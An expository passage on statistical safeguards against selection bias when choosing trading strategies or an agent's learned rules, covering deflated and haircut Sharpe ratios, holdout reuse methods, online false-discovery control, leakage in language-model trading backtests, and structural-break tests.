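Another way to correct a winner's score is to reduce it. Investors often cut the Sharpe ratio of a backtest by half, a discount they call a haircut. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, argue that the size of the cut should depend on the evidence. They start with p, the probability that a worthless strategy would do at least as well in a single test. For N independent trials, the probability that at least one does so well is

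adjusted p = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

They then find the Sharpe ratio that would give this adjusted probability in a single test. For example, a ratio of 0.75 over twenty years has a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 trials raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.32.

Weak results shrink much more than strong ones. With 100 trials, the result for a strategy of buying stocks that are cheap relative to their earnings falls 62%, from 0.43 to 0.16, while the result for a strategy that favors less volatile stocks falls 9%, from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the difference comes from the length of the records, about 50 years for the first strategy and nearly 90 for the second.

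In the running example, if 100 candidate rules have been tried, 40 successes from one of them are about as convincing as 36 successes from a rule that was the only candidate. After the same correction for the number of candidates, 34 successes are no better than chance.

Harvey and Liu also compare corrections that limit different kinds of error. In one example, six strategies have p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06, and five of them would pass a single test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, leaves one. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict but still limits the chance of any false discovery, leaves two. A method that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted strategies leaves four. Harvey and Liu prefer this last method for finance, where one bad strategy is rarely catastrophic.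 It also suits an agent choosing how to word its emails, but it is too lenient for an agent deciding which files are safe to delete.

A haircut ratio describes the strength of the evidence. It doesn't estimate how well the strategy will do. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compares methods for making that estimate. The best overall was the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the winning score toward the average of all the scores:

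estimate = average + s × (best − average)

s = 1 − (N − 2) × (noise variance) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If s comes out negative, the method sets it to zero. The noise variance is the variance a score would have from chance alone. When chance can explain nearly all of the spread between candidates, s is close to zero and the estimate is close to the average.

Pav ran 60,000 simulated searches and checked how well each method ranked the winners by their true Sharpe ratios. The rank correlation was 0.76 for James–Stein, 0.62 for subtracting the expected maximum, and 0.21 for the uncorrected score. When the correlations between the strategies' returns were above 0.75, luck moved all the scores together and so had little effect on which strategy won. In those cases the uncorrected score did best, at 0.46, and James–Stein fell to 0.32.

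If all 100 rules in the running example are useless, James–Stein will reduce the winner's 68% to about 50%, which is correct. If ten of the rules work, the winner will score about 75% and James–Stein will reduce that to about 58%, well below the true 65%. The estimate is too low because the method treats the rules as spread around one average, but here they form two groups. For searches with a few good candidates among many bad ones, Pav recommends a more complicated method called GMLEB.

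### What a strict bar rejects

A higher standard of proof rejects more of the lessons that looked good only by chance, but also more of the good ones. This table shows how three standards would work in the running example.

| Successes required in 50 uses | Chance that at least one of 100 useless rules passes | Chance that a given working rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (ordinary test at the 5% level) | 96% | 62% |
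| 37 (5% chance of any useless rule passing) | 5% | 12% |
| 40 (deflated score of 95%) | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Even if ten of the 100 rules work, there is an 85% chance that none of them reaches 40 successes. The only way to avoid this without lowering the standard is to collect more evidence. A rule that keeps succeeding 65% of the time will meet the raised standard after about 190 uses. If it were the only candidate, it would need only 30 uses.

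In *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, Zheng (2026) measured this drawback by planting strategies known to work. Each simulated search had 40 candidates with random daily returns, five of which also earned a small constant extra return. Pure search adopted the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio over 322 days. The admission rule adopted the best candidate that passed four checks, or nothing if none passed. One check required a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 95%. The other three covered the sample size, whether the profit held up across sub-periods, and whether it held up without the best five days.

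An admission rule that rarely adopts anything will make few mistakes even if its checks are worthless. Zheng therefore added a control that adopted pure search's choice at random, at the same rate as the admission rule adopted candidates. Zheng ran each setting 400 times. In the table, the strength of the planted strategies is their average extra return, measured in standard errors.

| Strength of planted strategies | False picks by pure search | Searches in which the admission rule adopted anything | False picks among those adoptions |
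|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a strength of 0.72, the admission rule adopted a strategy in only about seven searches, too few to tell whether the rule helped. At 1.44 it adopted about 19 strategies, all of them real. If the checks had carried no information, this would have happened only about 0.5% of the time, so they do more than reduce the number of adoptions.

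But the admission rule also missed most real strategies. At that strength, it found one in less than 5% of searches, while pure search found one in 76%. For every 100 searches, the admission rule avoided 24 false picks but gave up 71 real ones. It is worth using only if a false pick does about three times as much harm as a real one does good. In the running example, a useless rule does no worse than chance, so an agent this strict would lose more than it gained. The strict bar might be right if the agent used the rule to decide which safety checks to skip.

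Zheng concludes that the admission rule helps only when the planted strategies are weaker than about 2.5 standard errors. That boundary will depend on how common real strategies are. One in eight candidates was real here, and pure search would make more mistakes if a smaller share were real.

In a second set of simulations, the candidates' returns rose and fell with a real market, and the admission rule at first rejected every candidate, including planted strategies with a strength of 4. The market's swings were about three times as large as each strategy's own and hid the planted strategies' extra return. After Zheng subtracted the market return, the rule adopted a planted strategy of that strength in 98% of searches. An agent whose tasks vary in difficulty has a similar problem, and should compare its results with each rule to its results without that rule on similar tasks.

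Evidence that passing these tests predicts later profits is weaker. Santoni and colleagues combine the deflated Sharpe ratio and four other checks into one score. In simulations, the combined score separated real strategies from lucky ones almost perfectly, and the deflated ratio alone did nearly as well. On new market data, the combined score's correlation with later performance was only 0.013, but few of those strategies seem to have had any real advantage for it to detect.

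### When the inputs are uncertain

The most common objection is that nobody knows N, the number of trials. Nikolopoulos notes that in machine learning this number is often hidden inside an adaptive search. Harvey and Liu add that other researchers have also tried strategies and published only some of them. A complete log solves the problem for an agent's own trials, but not for rules it picked up elsewhere.

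An agent that doesn't know exactly how many rules it has tried can calculate how many useless rules would give an even chance that at least one scores as well by luck. For 34 successes in 50 uses, the answer is 90 rules. For 40 successes, it is about 58,000. If the agent knows only that it has tried between 50 and 500 rules, it should doubt a score of 34 but can trust a score of 40.

The standard error treats every return as a separate piece of evidence. The formula therefore can't hold in general when returns are correlated over time, although López de Prado says in his slides that it does. If we duplicated every return in a record, the average, spread, skew and kurtosis would stay the same while T doubled, so the formula would give a smaller standard error from the same evidence. Santoni and colleagues handle correlation over time with a separate correction, and López de Prado, Porcu and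 colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive a new standard error for returns whose volatility comes in bursts. Similarly, if an agent uses a rule ten times on one project, all ten uses may succeed for the same reason, in which case they should count as closer to one use than to ten.

The result also depends on how much we assume the Sharpe ratios of worthless trials vary. In the blog post's example, the 100 Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5, but sampling noise over five years would alone produce a variance of only about 0.2. If we use 0.2 for V, the bar falls from 1.79 to 1.14 and the deflated Sharpe ratio rises from 90% to 99%, so the strategy passes at the 95% level instead of failing.

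Santoni and colleagues use the noise-only value. Real differences between candidates also increase the measured spread, so using that spread instead would raise the bar when some candidates are good. In the running example, ten working rules among the 100 would raise it from 68% to about 71%. But the noise-only value is too low if outcomes are noisier than the formula assumes, as they may be when uses within a project succeed or fail together. An agent with a full log can calculate both bars and collect more uses of any rule that falls between them.

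## Checking a lesson on evidence that did not produce it

An agent can test a rule on new evidence instead of the record that made it look good. Suppose the agent in the running example picks the best of its 100 rules and uses it 50 more times. Luck in the first record doesn't carry over to the new uses, so the agent can judge them as if it had tried only one rule. It can then use the ordinary bar of 32 successes, which a working rule has a 62% chance of passing, compared with 12% for the stricter bar of 37. With 100 new uses, a working rule passes an ordinary 5% test about 91% of the time.

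### The holdout and how repeated use spoils it

A holdout is data set aside for such a check. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons to distrust holdouts in finance. A researcher usually knows how markets behaved during the holdout period, and this knowledge can influence the strategy's design. Short records are also hard to divide. The paper cites a rule of thumb that a holdout needs at least 1,000 observations in total, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. If the researcher sets aside the latest data, the most relevant evidence can't inform the design. Setting aside the earliest data instead means testing the strategy on conditions that may no longer exist.

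They also object that a holdout ignores the number of strategies tried. This is a problem only when the researcher looks at the holdout more than once. If the agent tests its best rule on new tasks, rejects it, then tests the second best on the same tasks and continues down the list, it is searching the holdout too. With 100 useless rules, the chance that at least one reaches 32 successes is again 96%.

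Repeated checks against the same holdout data do more damage when each result influences what the agent tries next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict new labels better than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation. About 500 attributes will pass that check by chance. When the analyst let 500 of them vote on each label, the vote was right for over 63% of the holdout records. Each chance correlation was tiny, but the analyst had kept only attributes whose correlations also appeared in the holdout, so their small effects added up there.

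An agent can unintentionally check a lesson on the same evidence that produced it, for example by editing a long instruction file and keeping every edit that raises its score on the same test tasks.

### Cross-validation for backtest overfitting

Instead of relying on one holdout, Bailey and colleagues divide the record in many ways and check how often the winner on one half does badly on the other. Their method, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, has five steps:

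1. Put the results in a table with a column for each candidate and a row for each day or task. Every candidate needs a result in every row.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping them in order.
3. List every way to choose half of the blocks. Four blocks give 6 splits, and 16 blocks give 12,870.
4. For each split, find the candidate with the best score on the chosen blocks, then find its rank among all candidates on the remaining blocks.
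5. Count the splits in which that winner ranks below the median. Their share of all splits is the probability of backtest overfitting.

In this small example, an agent replays 80 tasks with each of four rules. The table shows successes out of 20 in each block.

| Rule | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 46 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 42 |
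| 3 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 40 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 39 |

Rule 1 looks best overall. The six splits give these results:

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Successes there | Successes on the other blocks | Rank on the other blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Rule 1 | 26 | 20 | 3rd |
| C and D | Rule 3 | 22 | 18 | 4th |
| A and C | Rule 1 | 24 | 22 | 2nd |
| B and D | Rule 2 | 25 | 17 | 4th |
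| A and D | Rule 1 | 26 | 20 | 3rd |
| B and C | Rule 2 | 24 | 18 | 4th |

The winner lands in the bottom half in five of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 83%.

If all the candidates are useless and independent, the winner's rank on the other half is random, so the expected probability that it falls below the median is 50%. Bailey and colleagues report a figure near 100% for worthless strategies, but only because they again forced each strategy's gains and losses to cancel out over the whole record. Without that constraint, their search over 8,800 trading rules on random prices gave 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the figure fell to 13%.

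The paper suggests rejecting a search when the probability is above 5%, and says that using 16 blocks estimates it to within one percentage point. The estimate is less precise than that, because the calculation treats the 12,870 splits as separate evidence when they all reuse one record. In the example above, four useless rules could easily produce five bad splits out of six.

The probability of backtest overfitting also measures only rank. Ten wordings of one good rule will give a probability near 50%, because none is better than the others. The probability can also be low when the winner is bad, as Gencay found when a language model searched for stock-trading strategies. Over 102 recorded trials, the probability was just 1%, but the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 in the following four years. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank without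 earning much. In another of Gencay's searches, the probability was 80%, and the winner's ratio did fall, from 0.37 to −0.23.

### What the method assumes about change

Cross-validation of this kind treats all blocks as interchangeable. In some splits, the agent chooses a rule on later blocks and tests it on earlier ones. This is reasonable if the environment is stationary, but if it has changed, cross-validation can hide that a lesson no longer holds.

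Suppose a rule worked during the first eight of 16 blocks and then stopped working. Only one of the 12,870 splits puts all the old blocks in the half used to choose the rule and all the new ones in the half used to test it. In more than 99% of splits, the test half contains at least two blocks from the period when the rule worked. The rule may therefore rank well in most splits, and the agent will see a low probability of overfitting for a rule that no longer works. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a change that comes after the record ends.

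An agent should therefore also choose the rule on early blocks and test it on late ones, because that split matches how it will use the rule.

### Reusing a holdout safely

An agent can reuse a holdout if it learns very little about the holdout data from each check. Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, in which the agent submits each rule to a program instead of seeing the holdout itself. The program compares the rule's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, it returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the agent can't work out the exact holdout score by asking many similar questions.

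With enough holdout data, there is a high probability that every answer given before the budget runs out will be close to the rule's true score. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%.

A simpler method from the same paper, SparseValidate, returns only yes-or-no answers. The agent might ask whether a rule succeeds on at least 60% of the holdout tasks, and stop after ten rules have passed. With 100 rules, there are about 17 trillion possible sequences of earlier answers, but the data needed grows only with the logarithm of that number.

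In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) present a scoring method for machine-learning competitions. It shows a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a set step, only when that score beats the previous best by at least the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the score can improve only a limited number of times, and a contestant learns little from small random gains. The method's accuracy guarantee covers only the best score so far. The error in that score grows at most with the cube root of log(kn)/n, for k submissions and n holdout records.

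On an ordinary leaderboard, a contestant can submit random answers, keep the sets that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The resulting false gain in score grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of holdout labels. Blum and Hardt tried a version of this attack with 4,000 holdout labels. The ordinary leaderboard showed a large false gain, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce in the best of that many random entries.

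The table applies the formal guarantees to an agent that tests 100 rules and wants 95% confidence that the scores are within ten percentage points of their true values. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score.

| Method | What the agent sees | Holdout tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| One shared holdout, with all rules fixed beforehand | Every score | 415 |
| New tasks for every rule | Every score | 41,500 in total |
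| SparseValidate, at most ten passes | Pass or fail | About 1,900 |
| The Ladder | Rounded improvements | About 34,000 |
| Thresholdout, budget of ten | Training score, or a noisy holdout score | About 14 million |

These are worst-case figures, and Dwork and colleagues say their constants aren't meant for direct use. Their own experiment used 10,000 holdout records and looser settings. Still, an agent with a few thousand test tasks has enough data to get a guarantee from only one of the three reuse methods, pass-or-fail answers.

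Reusing test data doesn't always do harm. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions to a real competition and found little overfitting, and the Ladder's rankings were very close to the original ones. They suggest that contestants who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their old one are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

Several agents sharing one holdout need more data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one contestant controls several accounts, the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to copies of an agent that each get their own feedback and pool what they learn.

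All these guarantees assume that holdout tasks are independent draws from the same distribution as future tasks. If the holdout was collected in March and the environment changes in April, the guarantees no longer apply.

### Testing rules as they arrive

An agent that writes new rules every week can't predict how many it will test. Online control of false discoveries lets it accept or reject each rule as it arrives, while limiting the expected share of useless rules among those it accepts.

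One such method, LOND, divides an error allowance of 5% into an endless series of smaller amounts. For the i-th rule, the amount could be

bᵢ = 0.05 / (i × (i + 1))

The amounts bᵢ add up to 0.05. If the agent has already accepted D rules, it accepts the i-th rule when that rule's p-value is at most bᵢ × (D + 1). The final number of accepted rules is then at least D + 1, so a useless rule adds at most bᵢ × (D + 1) / (D + 1) = bᵢ to the expected share of false acceptances. Over all rules, that expected share is at most 5%.

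In the running example, the tenth rule would need 38 successes out of 50 if the agent had accepted none of the first nine, but only 36 if it had accepted four of them. The hundredth rule would need 41 if the agent had accepted none of the 99 before it. The argument holds only if each p-value is valid whatever happened in earlier tests, so an agent that uses earlier results to write new rules needs fresh data for every test.

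The agent also has to decide when to stop testing a rule. If it runs an ordinary 5% test after every use and stops at the first pass, even a useless rule will pass eventually. An e-value avoids this problem. It is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the rule is useless. For example, the agent can start with 1 and multiply by 1.3 after each success and by 0.7 after each failure. If a useless rule succeeds half the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected total stays at 1 however many times the agent tests the rule. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

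The agent can therefore check after every use and stop at any time. The multipliers are the chances of success and failure for a working rule (65% and 35%) divided by those for a useless one (50% each). A rule that succeeds 65% of the time will bring the total to 20 after about 66 uses, whereas an ordinary test done once at a planned time needs 30. To keep the chance of accepting any of 100 useless rules below 5%, the agent can require a total of 2,000, which takes about 166 uses.

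The agent can also combine e-values with LOND by accepting a rule when its e-value reaches 1 / (bᵢ × (D + 1)). The agent can then test several rules on the same tasks, and the 5% limit holds even if luck on those tasks affects the rules together. But it can't count outcomes it saw before writing the rule. A high e-value only shows that the rule beat chance at some point, and the rule may have expired since.

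### When the model has already seen the test

Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the agent before it makes its decisions. With a language model, this can happen even if the test data comes from a separate period, because the model's training data may include information about that period.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, and it named the right direction 75% of the time. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero. A backtest of the model on 2022 would therefore partly measure what it remembered.

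Xu and colleagues point out that dated inputs don't solve this, because the knowledge is in the model's weights. They add that a model may have learned a fact even if it fails to recall it when asked. A drop in performance after the cutoff is also ambiguous, since the market may have changed at the same time.

Leakage can also come from ordinary data handling. Wang tested a simple rule that trades on earnings news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.067% when each headline became available only at its time of publication. The date-based version had been trading at the closing price on news published after the close.

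A holdout doesn't catch these errors, because the same leak is present in both parts of the data. Gencay planted a strategy with access to future prices, and its Sharpe ratio went from 35 to 52 in the later test period.

Wang's benchmark checks for leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If anything shown to the agent up to that day changes, future data has leaked into its input. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but with other days it could miss leaks that lasted only one day. The check can't detect what the model remembers from training, so Wang also ran tests with company names and dates hidden to make the period harder to recognize.

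Nikolopoulos suggests running the whole process, from preparing data to choosing a strategy, on artificial data with no real patterns to find. An agent could do this with tasks whose outcomes are coin flips. If its checks accept useless rules much more often than they should, something in the process is wrong. But a model can't remember artificial data, so this test won't reveal leakage from training either.

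The best way to avoid testing a model on events covered in its training data is to use events after its training cutoff, or to test it live. However, live tests can't be repeated, and a newer model will need a newer test period. A coding agent has the same problem when it tests a rule on old bugs, since the model's training data may include the published fixes.

### What builders of trading agents check

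Few studies of language-model trading agents use these protections. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers, 75 of which reported a trading test. Only 21 of the 75 controlled for leakage, by testing after the model's training cutoff, testing live or using a model trained only on data from before the test. In 51 papers the test wasn't known to fall after the cutoff, and 50 of them used none of these controls.

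Twenty-three papers reported a number of trials, but 13 of them counted repeated runs of one configuration. Seven corrected a result for the number of trials, for example with a deflated Sharpe ratio. Five papers included trading costs, a leakage control and some count of trials.

Language models labeled the papers for the audit, and a second pass on 18 papers agreed with the first on leakage and trial counts 89% of the time. The 91 papers came from a curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang also sells research tools in this area, but has released the data so that others can check the counts.

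In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) describes a research system built around a holdout that can be opened only once. A language model proposes strategies in a fixed format, and ordinary code tests them on a discovery period and then a validation period. At most three candidates reach validation, and the required confidence rises with the number that do. Before opening the final holdout, the system permanently records that it has been used, so even a crash after that point doesn't allow a second look.

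The rejected strategy that came closest to passing sold options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. It passed eight of the nine holdout checks. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in discovery and 3.34 in validation, but 0.26 in the holdout. The holdout lasted only six months, which gives the ratio a standard error of about 1.4, so the strategy may still have some value. The result also can't show whether the strategy was lucky in the earlier periods or had stopped working by the holdout.

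Zhang counts two findings that passed in about two dozen research campaigns. One is that stocks with a high share of trading away from public exchanges later did worse. The other is that stocks that had fallen sharply recovered after days when the whole market crashed. The second finding is weaker evidence because the test had rejected the hypothesis registered in advance, which was that price gaps would continue.

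In a search of 232 simple rules for trading funds, four passed discovery, but they had made money because the market was rising. Some of them bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise, so the condition for buying carried no information. An agent can guard against this error by testing a rule's opposite on the same tasks. For example, if messages sent on other days do as well as messages sent on Tuesdays, sending them on Tuesday isn't what made them succeed.

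## Finding a structural break in a past record

When a rule that used to work starts to fail more often, the agent can search its record for a date when the rule's success rate changed. The tests economists use for this examine a complete record after the fact, which is a different problem from detecting a change while outcomes are still arriving.

The record should start after the agent chose the rule, because otherwise the end of its selection luck can look like a structural break.

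### A break at a known date

Suppose the agent's software was updated on a known day, and the agent wants to know whether a rule still works as well as it did before. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, fits one model to the whole record and then a separate model to each side of the date. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

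F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors from the single model, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate models, k is the number of coefficients in each model, and n is the number of outcomes. For a success rate, the model is an average, so k is 1. The sum of squared errors over m uses with success rate p is m × p × (1 − p).

If the rule succeeded in 65 of the 100 uses before the update and 50 of the 100 after it, S₁ is 22.75 and S₂ is 25. The success rate over all 200 uses is 57.5%, so S is 48.875. F is therefore 1.125 / (47.75 / 198) = 4.66. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.89 only 5% of the time, so the agent has fairly good evidence that the success rate fell.

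Getting that evidence took a little luck, because with 100 uses on each side of the break, the test detects a real fall from 65% to 50% only about 58% of the time. With 50 uses before the break and 20 after, it detects the same fall about 21% of the time. A result below the test's threshold is therefore weak evidence that the rule still works.

The Chow test also assumes that outcomes are equally noisy on both sides of the date. If a trader has 200 daily returns, and volatility doubles for the last 20 while the average stays the same, the test will falsely detect a change in the average about a quarter of the time, instead of the intended 5%. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) recommends tests that allow the variance to change too. Unequal variance is less of a problem for an agent that records only success or failure, because the variance is nearly the same at a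 success rate of 50% as at 65%. Revenue and customer ratings can become more variable while their average stays the same, so an agent that records them can get the same false detections as the trader.

Streaks cause false alarms as well, because a run of failures on one difficult project can look like a break.

### Searching for the date

Often the agent has no particular date in mind. It could run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest F, but picking the largest of many values makes a false positive more likely. With 200 uses and at least 30 on each side of the break, there are 141 possible dates. Even if the success rate never changed, the largest F will exceed the usual single-test threshold of 3.89 in more than a third of records.

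The economist Richard Quandt suggested using the largest F statistic across possible break dates in 1960, and Donald Andrews published a general treatment with critical values in 1993. In the Quandt–Andrews test, the analyst supplies the record in order and the range of dates to search, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the record. The test returns the largest F, the date where it occurred, and whether it exceeds the critical value, which is higher than for a single date chosen in advance. For a single success rate, the critical value is about 8.7.

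The F of 4.66 in the example is therefore convincing if the agent suspected the update beforehand, but not if it found the date by searching. Neighboring dates split the record in almost the same way, so searching all 141 raises the threshold only as much as about 16 independent tests would. If the 141 tests were independent, the threshold would be even higher, at about 13.

The critical values come from simulations. Andrews (2003) corrected one set of them in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. For models with eight coefficients, the original values were too low, so a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 8.4%.

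This table shows roughly how much evidence an agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a break in the middle of its record. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for the estimated date of the break, calculated with a standard approximation.

| Success rate before and after | Uses on each side, date known | Uses on each side, date unknown | Margin of error for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
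| 65% and 35% | 40 | 60 | ±30 uses |
| 65% and 50% | 170 | 250 | ±120 uses |
| 65% and 60% | 1,500 | 2,100 | ±1,000 uses |

A longer record makes the agent more certain that a break happened, but it doesn't narrow the margin of error for the date, because only the outcomes near the break help locate it. Casini and Perron add that the usual confidence intervals for the date are too narrow when the break is small. An agent may therefore know that a rule no longer holds but not which of its last few hundred outcomes are still relevant.

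The breaks that matter most to an agent are usually recent, and the test detects these poorly. Suppose the success rate fell from 65% to 50% only 20 uses ago, in a record of 200. The latest date the test considers is 30 uses from the end, so it compares the first 170 outcomes with a mixture of 10 old ones and 20 new ones. The expected difference is about one standard error, and the threshold is nearly three. Searching closer to the end wouldn't help much, because the agent has so few new outcomes that even at the true date the expected difference would be only 1.3 standard errors.

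Gradual change is also hard to find. If the success rate falls steadily from 65% to 50% over the whole record, the average rates in the two halves differ by only 7.5 percentage points.

### Several breaks

A single-break test can also miss a temporary change. Suppose a sales rule succeeds 65% of the time for 100 uses, 50% during a holiday season of 100 uses, and 65% again for the next 100. The expected success rates on the two sides of any split differ by at most 7.5 percentage points, half the real change.

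The Bai–Perron method, named after the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, looks for several breaks at once. The analyst supplies the record, a maximum number of breaks and a minimum length for each segment. For each number of breaks, the method finds the dates that minimize the total squared error. It returns the estimated number of breaks, their dates with margins of error, and a separate estimate for each segment.

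The method calculates the error of each possible segment once, because checking every combination of break dates would take too long. A record of 200 uses has about 1.3 million ways to place three breaks, but only 20,100 possible segments. The method then finds the best placement of one break in every stretch that starts at the beginning of the record, uses those results to find the best placement of two breaks, and so on.

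Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop. One approach tests whether one break is better than none, then two better than one, and so on. But this can stop too early, as in the holiday example, where one break is hardly better than none. Casini and Perron recommend first using a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. They report that it is almost as powerful as a test that starts with the correct number of breaks.

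An agent that knows that its environment returns to earlier conditions can require the segments before and after the holidays to share one success rate. Casini and Perron note that such restrictions, when correct, make the tests much more powerful. The method will still miss any period shorter than the minimum segment, and it represents a gradual decline as a series of abrupt steps.

### Adding up forecast errors

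The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, checks a record for a break without searching for its date. In the version that Brown, Durbin and Evans published in 1975, the analyst supplies the record and a regression model. The test forecasts each outcome using only earlier outcomes, divides the forecast error by its standard error, and adds the result to a running total. The errors tend to cancel if nothing has changed, but if the success rate has fallen, they are mostly negative and the total drifts downward. The test plots the running total and reports a break if the total crosses a boundary.

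For 200 outcomes, the boundary at the 5% level starts about 13 from zero and widens steadily to about 40. Suppose a rule's success rate falls from 65% to 50% after the first 100 uses. By the end of the record, the total will be about −21 on average, little more than halfway to the boundary, so the test will usually miss the break. The total stays this small partly because the forecasts are based on the average of all earlier outcomes, so they move toward the new success rate and the errors shrink.

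A recent break is even harder to detect, because the errors have had little time to add up. Casini and Perron also warn that CUSUM and other tests that don't model breaks explicitly can become less likely to detect a change as it gets larger. A large break increases the estimated noise, which can hide the break. CUSUM's advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to choose a number of breaks or a range of dates, and the plot shows roughly when the forecasts began to fail. A related test adds up squared errors to look for changes in variance.

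### The 2025 ADIA Lab challenge

A public competition in 2025 compared many ways to detect a break at a known date. ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ran it with CrunchDAO, a platform for data-science contests. CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge* describes the rules. Entrants received 10,000 synthetic series for training, each with roughly 1,000 to 5,000 values, a marked boundary, and a label showing whether a break had occurred there. Some breaks changed the average, and others changed the variance, the shape of the distribution or the way successive values depended on each other. For each new series, an entrant's program had to give a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that there was a break. (In the 2026 edition, which CrunchDAO describes in *ADIA Lab x Crunch*, the date is unknown and part of each series arrives one value at a time.)

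The organizers ranked entries by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of real breaks a detector catches against the share of unbroken series it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen series with a break scores higher than a randomly chosen series without one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

According to CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Open Benchmark Challenge*, the second-best entry scored 89.85%, the seventh 88.34% and the tenth 86.72%. With 10,000 test series, the standard error of each score is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, so small differences between neighboring places may be luck. The gap between second and tenth is too large to be luck.

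When breaks are rare, a detector with an AUC in this range can still raise many false alarms. Suppose an agent compares each rule's successes in its first 50 uses with those in its next 50. Sound rules succeed 65% of the time throughout, while broken ones drop from 65% to 50% after the first 50 uses. Ranking the rules by how far their successes fell gives an AUC of about 86%. If the agent flags every rule whose successes fell by at least eight, it will catch half of the broken rules and wrongly flag about 6% of the sound ones. If ten of 100 rules are broken, about half of the flagged rules will be sound.

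The second- and seventh-place entries both calculated many statistics for the values before and after the boundary, included the results of classical tests, and trained a classifier on the labeled examples. Both classifiers used gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge Solution*, by the runner-up, aParsecFromFuture, describes generating 2,408 statistics, including tests for differences in variance and in the whole distribution, and keeping the most useful. *Structural Break Detection*, by the seventh-place entrant, describes several hundred statistics, many of them ratios of a quantity after the boundary to the same quantity before it.

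Neural networks given the raw series did worse for at least one team. Hong and Gu first tried a model that compared the two segments as if they were sentences, and its AUC was close to random. For their final entry, which scored 88.62% on the public leaderboard, they also set out to extract as many informative statistics as possible.

These classifiers may depend on how the organizers generated the data. The most important input in the seventh-place entry was a measure of spread over the whole series, which ignored the boundary. It first accounted for 42% of total importance, and the entrant reduced this to about 24% by adding other inputs. A break can increase the overall spread, but a classifier could also learn that some kinds of synthetic series tend to contain breaks, which wouldn't help an agent with its own records. Agents also rarely have thousands of records with known breaks, though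 they could simulate some.

### Overfitted detectors

*Performance Summary*, from one entrant's project, reports tests of 25 detectors on two datasets, A and B. The detector that ranked first on A fell to sixth on B, and its AUC dropped from 79% to 65%. The detector that ranked second on A fell to tenth. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, rose from last place to ninth.

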